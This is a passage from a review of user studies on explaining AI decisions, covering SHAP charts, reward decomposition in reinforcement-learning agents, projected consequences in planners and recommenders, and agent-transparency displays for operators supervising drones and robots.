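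Their most worrying result is that 91% of participants, when asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain factor increased, expected it to rise or fall. The correct answer was that they couldn't tell from the charts. The model added up the results of many decision trees, so an increase in a factor could raise the price, lower it or leave it unchanged. The researchers suspect that people relied on common sense, for instance that more crime makes houses cheaper.

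This mistake is possible even with a weighted sum. Flat A's rent contribution is −0.075 when measured from the average, but improving the flat's factor value for rent from 0.4 to 0.5 would still raise the score by 0.05. The negative bar means only that flat A does worse than average on rent. Someone who wants to know what a change would do needs a different explanation, such as a counterfactual.

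Contribution charts can still help people notice that something is wrong with a model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports studies in which 818 non-experts looked at SHAP and several other kinds of chart and answered questions about models that decide on loans. Charts that explicitly showed the size of each factor's effect improved people's understanding and slightly improved their detection of bias, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. People who understood a biased model better also trusted it less, mostly because they had noticed the bias.

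An explanation of a bad model ought to work that way, but this gives a company an awkward incentive. Kaufman and colleagues found that changing the chart could make people perceive less bias and trust the model more, even though the model was just as biased. A rise in trust is therefore poor evidence that a contribution chart works as it should.

### Splitting the reward that a learning agent expects

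Unlike the models so far, which make a single prediction, a reinforcement-learning agent makes a series of choices and learns from the rewards that follow. It estimates a value Q(s,a), the total future reward it expects from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and usually takes the action with the highest value. The total alone doesn't show why one action has a higher value than another. An attack worth 80 points might be expected to cause 80 points of damage to the enemy and no losses, or 200 points of damage and 120 points of losses.

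Reward decomposition keeps the types of reward apart from the start. Before training, the designer divides the reward into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. The agent learns a separate value for each type *c*, and the total is their sum:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

A chart can then show one bar per reward type for each action. The bars add up exactly to the action's score, so the chart doesn't need Shapley values. The agent's choice depends directly on this sum, whereas SHAP analyses a model after training and often just estimates the contributions.

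Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe one way to learn the separate values. After each action in training, the agent updates every one of them:

new Q_c(s,a) = (1 − α) × old Q_c(s,a) + α × (R_c + γ × Q_c(s′,a′))

Here R_c is the reward of type *c* that the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the action it takes next. The learning rate α controls how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count less. Anderson and colleagues used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

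Suppose the agent attacks an enemy and estimates the damage to friends at −10. The attack harms no friends, so R_c is 0. The agent then attacks a friendly fort, an action with an estimated value of −100 for this type of reward. The new estimate for the first action is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (0.9 × −100) = −18. Attacking the enemy now looks more harmful to friends only because the agent attacked the fort next.

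Each reward bar is therefore a forecast as well as a contribution. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts reward decomposition among the explanations that show expected outcomes. The contributions for the flats, by contrast, divide up a score that the system has calculated from facts it already has. The forecast is rough because the bars use discounted points. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 points that comes three steps later adds only 72.9 to a bar. A bar also doesn't show whether the reward will come from one large success or many small ones.

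The survey also describes reward difference explanations, which subtract one action's bar from another's for each reward type. A related method, the minimal sufficient explanation, keeps only the reward types needed to justify the choice, much as Erwig and Kumar's method does for the choice of a car.

### A tank with 24 bars

Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars in a controlled experiment, first presented in a shorter conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They built a simple strategy game in which an agent controls a tank and, at each decision, attacks one of up to four objects on a map. The agent gains points when enemies are damaged and loses points when friends or its own tank are damaged. For each possible attack, the chart showed six reward types, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns and cities. Four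 possible attacks therefore produced 24 bars.

The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None were computer science majors or had taken an AI course, though about half studied engineering and most had experience with strategy games. They worked through 14 of the agent's decisions in sessions of about two hours. One group saw only the game and the agent's actions. A second group also saw the reward bars, and a third also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. The fourth group saw both the bars and the maps.

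The researchers made the maps by changing one input at a time, such as an object's health or which side it was on, and measuring how much the agent's estimate moved. The maps therefore show which inputs affected the estimate, while the bars show which outcomes the agent predicted.

At each decision, participants predicted what the agent would attack and gave a reason. They saw its choice and the explanation only afterwards, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions for four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score and attacks enemies instead of friends, and made small adjustments for finer points and mistakes.

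Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with none (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the two groups that saw bars and compared them with the two that didn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence (p = 0.086). The pooled comparisons used all 124 people, while each separate group had only about 30, so the lack of a significant result for bars alone doesn't show that they are useless without maps. However, the researchers assigned explanations to whole sessions of up to six people but analysed the participants individually. If people in the same session were alike, the p-values would be somewhat too low.

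People seem to have learned mainly about the agent's aims from the bars. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars. That point was worth a quarter of the basic marks, and the bars show it almost directly, which may explain much of their advantage. The saliency maps seem to have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to being destroyed. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen maps.

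The agent also had an unintended flaw, which the researchers called paranoia. Its bars often forecast heavy damage to friends, even for attacks on enemies, although after training it never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option. The researchers traced this flaw to the training method. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random to explore, and some of those attacks hit friends. The update rule passed these losses back to earlier actions, as in the example above. After training, the agent stopped attacking at random but still forecast the damage.

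Eight participants noticed the exaggerated forecasts, and all eight had seen the bars. This is good evidence that the bars showed people something they couldn't easily learn by watching the game. But about 60 people had seen the bars, so most of them missed the exaggeration. To spot it, a person had to notice the large negative bars and then remember that the agent hardly ever did what those bars forecast.

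People who saw bars also reported more mental demand on the NASA Task Load Index than people who saw only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.54, p = 0.007). This comparison left out the group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much demand bars add compared with no explanation. People who saw both bars and maps felt more pressed for time than the separate effects of the two would predict.

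Understanding the agent in general did not reliably help people predict its next move. No group clearly improved over the 14 decisions, and each group was the most accurate at some of them. At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. One participant without explanations predicted this using that simple rule, while one who had seen both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, the sides and the enemies' health, and predicted wrongly.

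The bars helped most when the agent did something that looked foolish. It ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, even when a tank was threatening a friendly city. Most people failed to predict such a decision, and about two-thirds of the few who predicted it correctly had seen bars. None of the six reward types was for damaging a tank, so the bars gave people a clue that attacking one earned the agent little.

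Seeing bars also changed how people made predictions. Many tried to imagine which bars the agent would display next and chose the action with the tallest ones. People who saw only bars referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group. That could be a problem outside a game, because someone imagining the explanation may pay less attention to the situation.

The group with both explanations saw a row of saliency maps for every reward type, while the group with only maps saw a single row, so it is hard to tell how much of the overload came from combining two formats and how much from the amount of material. The researchers list this as a weakness of the design and doubt whether the results would carry over to games with hundreds of possible actions.

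### Working out what an agent wants

If reward bars are mainly useful for revealing an agent's aims, they should help people identify those aims. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested this with two games in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained several agents for each game with different rewards and asked people to work out each agent's priorities. In a driving game, one agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. For each pair of these, such as speeding up and changing lanes, participants had to say which had higher priority for the agent.

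Two of the four groups watched short videos of the agent, and the other two saw still images from the same kinds of moments with reward bars underneath. Within each pair, one group saw moments drawn at random and the other saw moments that an algorithm had picked because the choice of action made a big difference. After exclusions, the driving study had 127 participants and a study of the arcade game Pac-Man had 159.

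In both games, people who saw bars identified the priorities significantly better than people who saw videos, however the moments were chosen (p between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving, and below 0.001 for Pac-Man). Showing important moments rather than random ones helped people who watched videos of Pac-Man, but not of driving. Among people who saw bars, it made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped when priorities were close. For the driver with 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of people who saw bars for important moments ranked the two correctly, compared with 44% of those who saw bars for random moments, and 26% and 18% of the two video groups. The groups were small, so the gap between 55% and 44% could easily be chance.

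The bars replaced the videos in this experiment, so people who saw them performed better even though they couldn't watch the agent move, which makes the result more impressive. But the task suited the bars extremely well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because a person could often answer by finding the tallest bar. The Pac-Man study was also somewhat circular, because the researchers determined each agent's true priorities from its actions and its Q-values, and the bars show those Q-values. The driving study is the fairer test, since the researchers had set the order of the rewards themselves.

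In Pac-Man, a factor's contribution can also differ from its weight. An agent trained on the plain points concentrated on normal pills, worth 1 point each, rather than ghosts, worth at least 20, because the maze contains a huge number of normal pills. Someone who saw only a list of rewards would expect the agent to hunt ghosts. The agent's bars showed its focus on pills because they depend on both what each item is worth and how much reward of each type the agent expects to collect.

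People who saw bars were no more satisfied or confident than people who watched videos of important moments, even though they did better.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) later proposed a general method with the same logic as this experiment. Researchers train separate agents for different goals in the same environment, then test whether people can tell from an explanation which goal an agent is pursuing. The researchers know the right answer in advance, which is rare in research on explanations. However, a person can correctly identify an agent's goal and still miss a bad choice the agent makes in pursuing it.

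### Accurate bars from false information

A contribution chart can describe a calculation perfectly even when an input is false, as with flat A's commute. Better methods for computing contributions don't help with this, because they make the chart match the system's calculation more closely, and that calculation includes the false input.

Printing the inputs next to the bars helps more. Rago and colleagues' charts gave the patient's own value and the baseline value for each factor. Suppose the 65-year-old patient's record wrongly said that she had difficulty swallowing. A bar labeled only "swallowing" would make the error hard for her doctor to notice, but the doctor could check "difficulty swallowing: yes" by asking her.

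The doctor could then use the removal figures to see how much the error matters. Subtracting 30.8 points from 31.9% leaves a risk of 1.1%, below the 3% at which British guidelines recommend referral for suspected cancer. A Shapley value can't be subtracted this way, because it averages over many combinations of the other factors. But the removal figures work for only one correction at a time. If both the age and the indigestion in the record were wrong, subtracting both figures would give a risk of −19%, so she would have to run the calculation again.

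Reward bars make false information harder to spot because they divide the score by type of outcome rather than by input. If the agent in the tank game had the wrong figure for a fort's health, the mistake might change the bar for damage to enemy forts, but the chart wouldn't show that the fort's health was the cause. A saliency map would show that the agent's estimate depended on the fort's health, but the person would still need to see the figure and know that it was wrong.

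## Explanations that show what will follow from the choice

The tank agent's bars showed forecasts in points, which mean little outside the game. A projected consequence states the forecast in familiar terms, such as minutes, euros or a child's missed music lesson, so people can more easily compare it with their own experience. To produce one, a designer needs a method for turning the system's data into a claim about the future, and that method largely determines how much of the claim people can check.

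### Sentences written by rule

The simplest method needs no model of the future. Lubos and colleagues used rules to pick from sentences they had written in advance. Someone who wanted to lose weight and got a suitably light recipe would read that its calories and fat "will support you in losing weight".

Some of these sentences are much easier to check than others. A parent can count children and bedrooms to confirm that the children will have to share. The sentence about weight mentions calories without giving a number, so the reader has to trust the nutritional data, the designers' idea of a suitable meal and the assumption that one dinner makes a difference. The designers also wrote "will" where "may" would have been more accurate.

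Lubos and colleagues tested such sentences on 114 people, recommending a recipe to 63 and a flat to 51. Participants entered their preferences and then saw one recommendation, with an explanation as the only information about it. Some read positively worded consequences, some read negatively worded ones (the meal "will not interfere with your aim of losing weight"), and the rest read a list of the item's features. They then rated how likely they were to choose the item, and the researchers measured how long they took.

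| Mean result | Positive wording | Negative wording | Feature list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Perceived transparency, out of 5 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Decision time, everyone | 131.6 s | 133.0 s | 159.3 s |
| Decision time, recipes | 130.5 s | 138.8 s | 147.5 s |
| Decision time, flats | 132.9 s | 125.7 s | 173.1 s |

Perceived transparency is how well people felt the explanation helped them understand why the system recommended the item. The researchers report no significant difference in either rating and describe the gain in satisfaction as a trend.

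The only significant gain in speed came with positively worded consequences for recipes, where people decided faster than with either alternative. The average difference in time was larger for flats but not significant. The tests compared ranks, so a few very slow readers may have produced much of that average difference. Length doesn't explain the faster decisions, because the consequence texts had 338 to 749 characters and the lists had 186 to 524. People may have decided faster because the consequences were clearer or because they thought less about the choice. The task had no right answer, so we can't tell which from this study.

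The system didn't show people why their item had ranked first. It removed items that broke strict requirements, such as a maximum rent, and ranked the rest by a weighted utility score whose weights it never displayed. The researchers asked people how much each consequence mattered to them, and for flats the monthly rent mattered most. But people couldn't tell whether their priorities differed from the system's. The study also didn't test whether people could detect a wrong recommendation.

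### Simulating an agent's next steps

Designers can project the consequences of a learning agent's choices by simulating what follows from them. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to do this in answer to a user's question. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right and then up.

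The simulation uses a transition model, which gives the probability of each situation that could follow an action. The program starts from the current situation, applies the agent's usual choice, moves to the next situation and repeats this for a set number of steps. It then does the same for the user's alternative. Small models called classifiers detect situations such as being next to a forest, and a template turns the results into a sentence about what the agent will mostly do and which good and bad outcomes will follow.

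To simulate the alternative, the researchers add a bonus to the actions the user asked about:

Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)

Q_t is the value the agent has learned for an action, Q_I is the bonus, and Q_f is the value that guides the simulated alternative. The bonus fades with the distance *d* from the current situation, in proportion to e^(−(d/σ)²), where the designer chooses σ. Suppose the agent values going up at 10 and going right at 7, and the bonus for going right starts at 3.3. Going right is worth 10.3, so the simulated agent goes right. At a distance of σ, the bonus is about 1.2, so with the same learned values, going right is worth only 8.2 and the simulated agent returns to its usual behaviour. The user therefore sees what would happen if the agent followed the suggestion for a while, which may not be what they meant.

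A more serious omission is chance, because the method builds a single path by picking the most probable next situation at every step. If each of five steps carries a 10% risk of ending in a trap, the most probable path contains no trap, although the agent has a 41% chance of falling into one. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a designer could keep the full set of possible paths, but their sentence templates have no place for probabilities.

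The program also loses some information when it compares the two paths, because it keeps only the consequences unique to one of them. If one path goes through the forest once and the other does so five times, the explanation can omit the forest.

A user can check the projection afterwards by watching the agent. Until then, they have to trust the classifiers and a transition model that may have been learned from data.

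In a pilot study, the researchers showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which one better helped them understand the agent. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave a lot of information. The researchers note that the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple game, so an explanation of one move may have seemed trivial. They didn't test what people had understood.

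### Averages, and the routes a robot rejected

Another way to deal with chance is to average over it. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, did this for a robot that delivers packages inside a building. Its planner considers travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, meaning how much the robot drives through private areas. For each of these factors, the planner calculates an expected total:

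J_i(s) = q_i(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) × J_i(s′)

Here J_i(s) is the total for factor *i* from situation *s* onwards, *a* is the action the plan prescribes in *s*, q_i is the amount expected from that action alone, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest weighted sum of these totals. Each projection is therefore also part of the score, whereas the sentences about recipes were not.

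A user might read that the expected travel time is 10 minutes and the expected number of collisions is 0.8. Unlike the most probable path, an average includes unlikely events, but it doesn't show how likely each outcome is. An average of 0.8 collisions could mean an 80% chance of one collision or an 8% chance of ten.

Intrusiveness, like quiet in the example of the flats, has no natural unit. Sukkerd and colleagues count places instead, so the user reads that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. A designer could treat quiet similarly by telling people which rooms get street noise.

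The projections for one route don't show whether another route would be better. The planner therefore takes each factor in turn and looks for a route that improves on it. It considers only routes that can't be improved on one factor without getting worse on another. The explanation describes up to three of these alternatives and how much worse each would be on other factors. For example, another route might be 5 minutes shorter but add 0.4 expected collisions, and the robot rejected it because the time saved didn't outweigh the added collisions. This gives people information about the weights in units they can judge. If 0.4 collisions outweigh 5 minutes, the robot treats one collision as worse than a delay of 12.5 minutes.

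The researchers tested this with 99 online workers, after excluding seven who gave invalid answers. Each worker received a set of priorities expressed as prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged in three scenarios whether the robot's route was the best available for those priorities. In half of the scenarios overall, the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the route on a map and its projected time, collisions and intrusiveness, but only one group also saw the rejected alternatives. Because no group went without projections, the experiment shows only what alternatives add to a projection.

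The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with the alternatives (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The coefficients of the researchers' regression imply these chances of a correct answer for a typical person and question:

| | Route fits the priorities | Route doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Projections for the robot's route | 68% | 44% |
| Projections plus rejected alternatives | 89% | 75% |

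Without the alternatives, people did slightly worse than chance when the robot had the wrong priorities, even though they knew what its route would lead to. Participants were about as confident in these scenarios as in the others.

The alternatives turned much of the task into arithmetic. If a collision costs $200, an alternative route that saves 5 minutes gains $300 and loses only $80 to its 0.4 extra collisions, so the robot's route can't be the best. Few people could put a price on a collision in real life, so the benefit would probably be smaller outside the experiment. The researchers didn't include any false projections, so their results show that people can learn to spot a robot with the wrong priorities, but not whether they would spot one that gives the wrong travel time.

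### What another plan would give up

When a plan can't achieve everything a person wants, the most useful projection may be what they would lose by changing it. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested a tool that lets users ask why a plan lacks something. In one of their examples, a parent wants to take a friend to the sports centre, a child to the music school and grandma to the supermarket in one afternoon, but can't do all three. If the plan includes the first two trips and the parent asks why grandma's is missing, they learn that adding it would mean giving up one of the others.

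To find such answers, an algorithm searches for minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, though a plan could achieve the rest if any one were dropped. The three trips form a minimal conflict if any two of them can be taken together. To answer a question about a missing goal, the tool looks for conflicts between that goal and goals the current plan achieves, and lists the achieved goals involved.

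This is a stronger claim than a forecast, because it covers every possible plan. The parent can test it by asking the tool to plan all three trips and seeing that it finds no plan. But the test uses the same model of the afternoon, so it can't reveal an error in that model. If the tool has the wrong closing time for the supermarket, it may rule out a plan that would work, and the list of trips won't show the parent why. The answer also contains no probabilities, so the parent can't tell a safe plan from one that would fail in heavy traffic.

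Eifler and colleagues ran the experiment in three settings: family trips, package deliveries and a Mars rover. Each had 100 participants, half of whom could ask questions, and many people took part in more than one setting. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and people could earn a bonus of up to £2.50 for finding high-scoring plans within about 30 minutes.

The group with explanations had higher average scores in all three settings. The difference was significant throughout in the family setting and from 15 minutes onwards for deliveries. It was never significant for the rover, where the group without explanations scored nearly as high by the end. The rover problem had 102 minimal conflicts, compared with 25 for the family and 37 for the deliveries. People who had already used the tool in another setting did better on the rover problem than newcomers, so some of the difficulty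 may have come from learning the tool.

The researchers excluded people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, which applied to a quarter of first-time users. They couldn't apply the same rule to the other group, so if the excluded people were less motivated than average, the explanations would look more helpful than they were.

Among the people without explanations, about 16% said they would have liked to know how the goals depended on each other, which is what the tool explains. Another 14% asked about the rules of the problem, such as whether a truck could return the way it had come. They wanted to check the model itself, and a list of goals to give up wouldn't have helped them do that.

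In a follow-up, *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) let people ask questions in their own words. A language model translated each question into a formal one, a separate program computed the answer, and the language model reworded it in ordinary language. The researchers compared this with fixed questions and template answers in a study where 131 people worked on a harder family problem with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts.

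Average scores were almost the same, at 20.8 out of 27 with the language model and 20.5 with the templates, but people rated the language model's explanations as significantly more helpful. The model correctly translated 91 of the 100 questions the researchers checked. Users also had to trust its summaries of the answers, which often left out information because there were 224 conflicts. The researchers did not measure whether these summaries were correct.

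### Pictures of the outcome

Image and video models can now show people projected consequences. *Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that guides people through a task using an augmented-reality headset, which displays instructions over what they see. A language model drafts the steps, and people review them in advance. During the task, other models generate videos of how to carry out a step and images of what a mistake would lead to.

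In the study, 24 people each painted on a tablet, played a survival game and mixed a cocktail. They had a different kind of guidance for each task: headset instructions alone, instructions with generated videos, or the full system with its previews of consequences. When painting, people with the full system completed 83% of the steps without a recorded error, compared with 63% for those with videos and 47% for those with instructions alone. Only the difference between the full system and instructions alone was significant.

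In a later quiz about painting, people who had used the full system scored 75%, against 54% for the video group and 67% for the group with instructions alone. The difference from the video group was significant when the researchers corrected for the three comparisons within painting, but not when they corrected for all nine across the tasks. Quiz scores for the other two tasks showed no significant differences. With eight people per group in each task, these results are only suggestive. The full system also added explanatory text and required people to choose between methods, so the study can't isolate the effect of the pictures.

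Some participants said in interviews that they used the images of mistakes to check what they were doing, but one saw no connection between the image and their own problem and wanted to know which value or setting to change. Sun and colleagues conclude that an explanation that shows an outcome also needs to link it to the user's current action.

In their example, a sun painted on its own layer can look identical to one painted on the background layer. The difference matters only when someone later tries to move the sun on the background layer and damages the background. Even a perfectly accurate picture of the finished sun would therefore leave out this consequence.

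Users also have to take much of a generated preview on trust. When a user looks ahead to a later step, the system generates the preview from the current screen, without simulating the steps in between. Some videos contained visible errors, which one participant handled by checking the images against the text, the objects and common sense, while another trusted the system by default. A realistic picture also doesn't show how likely the outcome is.

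### The cause behind the outcome

People who explain plans to each other usually describe more than the outcome. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), 20 people explained why an added restriction made a plan worse or impossible. In one task, a truck delivers meat to a butcher and cereal to a grocer. A refrigerated truck can make both deliveries with 25 minutes of driving, but an unrefrigerated one needs 35, so the consequence of choosing it is a 10-minute delay. The cause is that uncooled meat spoils after 21 minutes, so the driver has to take a longer route that reaches the butcher first.

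Of the 160 explanations, 123 included a cause and 37 only described how the plans differed. To test whether a stated reason really was a cause, the researchers removed it from the problem and planned again:

convergence = 1 − (difference that remains ÷ original difference)

If meat never spoiled, both trucks could take the 25-minute route, leaving no difference between them, so the convergence would be 1. Of the 265 reasons participants gave, 159 fully accounted for the difference, 58 partly accounted for it and 48 were irrelevant. Many of the irrelevant reasons came from a task about a satellite, in which people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while it was busy with something else.

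This suggests that people who see only an outcome may guess the cause and get it wrong. It is weaker evidence that they prefer causes to consequences, because participants were already told which plan was worse and asked to explain why. Causes clearly make a plan easier to check. A driver with a cool box in the truck could see at once that the meat wouldn't spoil, but couldn't tell from "10 minutes longer" that the planner had overlooked the box.

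### Whether projections inform or persuade

A vivid projection may help people judge an option, or it may just make the option more attractive. Lubos and colleagues checked for the second effect by having participants rate a recommended item from its explanation, then rate it again from a full description without knowing it was the same item. A higher first rating suggests that the explanation oversold the item.

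For flats, the first rating was on average 0.4 points higher with positive wording, and 0.2 higher with either negative wording or the feature list. For recipes, it was 0.1 higher with positive wording, 0.3 lower with negative wording and 0.6 lower with the list. The researchers describe the positive wording as slightly persuasive. For recipes, however, it also led to ratings closest to those based on the full description, so it was the most informative explanation on this measure.

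The measure has weaknesses. If one person overrates a flat by two points and another underrates it by two, the average difference is zero even though the explanation misled both. The full description wasn't a neutral standard either. It came with a computer-generated picture, and for flats the researchers had ChatGPT write it in the style of an advertisement. An explanation that oversold a flat as much as the advertisement did would look accurate.

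The two wordings also differ in meaning. Saying that a meal "will support you in losing weight" means that it helps, while saying that it "will not interfere" means only that it does no harm. People who respond more warmly to the first wording may be responding to the stronger claim. That claim misleads them if it is false, and the nutritional data may have justified only the weaker one.

Omitting drawbacks is probably a greater risk than enthusiastic wording. Lubos and colleagues' system told people about drawbacks when an item didn't meet all their preferences. A company could drop those sentences, and the rest would still be true. To find out whether projections persuade people in a harmful way, researchers would need to test them on both good and bad recommendations. Informative projections should make people more likely to accept the good ones and less likely to accept the bad ones,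 while merely persuasive projections would increase acceptance of both.

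## Operators of unmanned vehicles who see an agent's reasoning and projections

In the 2010s, military researchers tested explanations of both good and bad recommendations. An operator who supervises several drones, boats and ground vehicles at once can't plan every move alone, so a software agent proposes plans and the operator has to notice when one is wrong. In the experiments, people played the operator in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much the display showed about the agent.

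### Three levels of information

Most of these experiments use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The model borrows from a theory that people first perceive what is around them, then understand it, then anticipate what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, gives the example of a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft, works out what they are trying to do and judges whether they will attack.

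The model applies the same steps to what an agent's display should contain:

- Level 1 shows what the agent is doing, including its goal, its status and the plan it proposes.
- Level 2 shows why, including the constraints, risks and trade-offs it considered.
- Level 3 shows what the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain these forecasts are.

These levels don't correspond exactly to weights, contributions and projections. One display that Chen and colleagues suggest for level 2 shows a vehicle's fuel as a row of blocks, some of which turn red if a plan would take the fuel below the refuelling line. The red blocks show a projected consequence. Level 2 can also include a chart of weights or a plain statement of fact, so a reader can't tell from the level alone what participants in an experiment saw.

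Chen and colleagues want transparent displays to help operators accept an agent's plans when they are right and override them when they are wrong. They don't expect transparency alone to raise trust, and a display that reveals an unreliable agent should lower it.

### Choosing between a first and a second plan

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, measured both. For each mission, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. Plan B was better in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's wishes. Participants received messages before each mission, some of them relevant, so they could know something the agent had not taken into account.

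Every participant completed eight missions with each of the three displays Bhaskara describes. The first showed only the plans, such as which boat would search which sector. The second added the agent's reasoning, as text and as a wheel of wedges whose sizes and colours represented factors such as speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. The third added uncertainty by making a wedge or a vehicle icon see-through and including a line such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

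| | Plans only | Plus reasoning | Plus reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose plan A when it was better | about 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Chose plan B when it was better | about 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Correct choices overall | about 68% | about 80% | about 86% |

Bhaskara gives the results for the first display only as differences from the second, so the 76% and 55% come from subtraction. The bottom row is the average of the other two, weighted by the experiment's ratio of five good recommendations to three bad ones. Someone who always accepted plan A would have been right 63% of the time, so people who saw only the plans did little better.

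Seeing the agent's reasoning helped people both when its recommendation was good and when it was bad. Suppose a message says that the commander now cares most about coverage, and the display shows that the agent picked plan A for its speed. The operator can see that the agent used the wrong priorities, which they couldn't tell from the plan alone.

Showing the agent's uncertainty helped people almost entirely when its recommendations were bad. Bhaskara suggests that it encouraged them to question the agent. They didn't reject more of the good plans, so they seem to have become better at telling good plans from bad ones, not just more suspicious.

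The task made this easier than it would be in real life. Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, points out that participants couldn't change a plan or reject both, so someone who disliked both had to pick the less bad one. With only two options, anyone who rightly rejected plan A automatically found the better plan. The information shown about the agent's reasoning was always accurate, so the experiment can't show whether people would catch a false figure, such as the wrong commute for flat A.

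Trust rose less clearly than accuracy. On a questionnaire about the agent's decisions, people trusted it more with the third display than with the first, but the second display didn't differ significantly from either. Their trust in the agent's analysis of information didn't differ significantly between displays, which Mercado and colleagues expected because the information was accurate throughout. Response time and workload didn't differ significantly either.

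The third display counts as level 3 in the model, but as Bhaskara describes it, it added information about uncertainty. The gain from 67% to 81% is therefore weak evidence that showing projected consequences helps, since knowing that fog may affect a boat's speed is different from knowing when the boat will probably arrive.

### Adding projections before uncertainty

Later work separated the two. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that helps people defend a base with a team of different vehicles. According to Bhaskara and Chan, earlier reports by the same group describe an experiment in which people again chose between plans A and B, and plan B was better about a third of the time.

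All three displays in that experiment included reasoning. The first showed how heavily the agent weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, with a few facts about the vehicles, such as that a drone called Hawk was the fastest. The second added how well the agent predicted each plan would do on these four factors, and its prediction that Hawk would arrive first. The third added what information the agent lacked and what it assumed instead. In one mission, it lacked information about how long a search for a man would take and assumed that he would be found quickly.

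The change from the first display to the second is particularly relevant to the choice between weights and projections. It is like giving someone who has seen only the weights for the two flats a forecast of how each flat will do on rent, commute and quiet. With both weights and forecasts, an operator could see whether plan A's advantages fell on the factors the agent weighted most heavily. But no group saw the forecasts without the weights.

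According to Bhaskara, people in the 2016 study accepted good plans least often with the first display and most often with the third, but it's unclear from the report whether the differences were significant. Chan describes a 2017 report in which people made more correct decisions when they had the reasoning, the projections and the uncertainty. They didn't report more workload, but they took longer to decide than with the first display. Neither Bhaskara nor Chan says how much the projections improved accuracy before the uncertainty was added.

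In their ratings, however, people found the agent most usable, and trusted its decisions most, when they saw projections without uncertainty. They trusted it most to handle information when they also saw the uncertainty. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a summary of the Army's programme, that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further.

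Two other experiments reviewed by Bhaskara added projections to a display that already gave reasons. In a 2016 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, people monitored a robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. Red blocks showed the robot's projected resource use, from one block for low to three for severe. The researchers paused the simulation to ask participants questions about the robot.

When the display added projections to the robot's reasoning, people gave better answers about what would happen to the robot than they did with reasoning alone. This is unsurprising, since they had just seen the robot's predictions. They also gave better answers about the robot's reasoning, even though that part of the display hadn't changed. But they did not do significantly better on those questions than people who had seen neither reasoning nor projections, so the result is hard to interpret. When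 the display also showed uncertainty, scores no longer differed significantly from those with the simpler displays.

In the other experiment, by Wright and colleagues in 2015, people chose routes for a team of soldiers, trying to use as few resources as possible. One display used colour to show the resources each stretch of road would take, a second added reasons, and a third also added a bar graph projecting how each choice would affect total resource use. In the first part, the display made no significant difference to resource use. The second part included a robot that needed fuel and battery power. People used less fuel with reasons than with the coloured map alone, but those who also had the projections used more fuel than those with only the map and reasons. Battery use did not show this pattern.

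Surprisingly, the projections didn't help, even though they showed what people were trying to save. This may be a chance result, since it appeared for only one resource in one part of the study, but it is a reason to doubt that adding a relevant forecast always improves decisions.

### Trust in a robot that travels with soldiers

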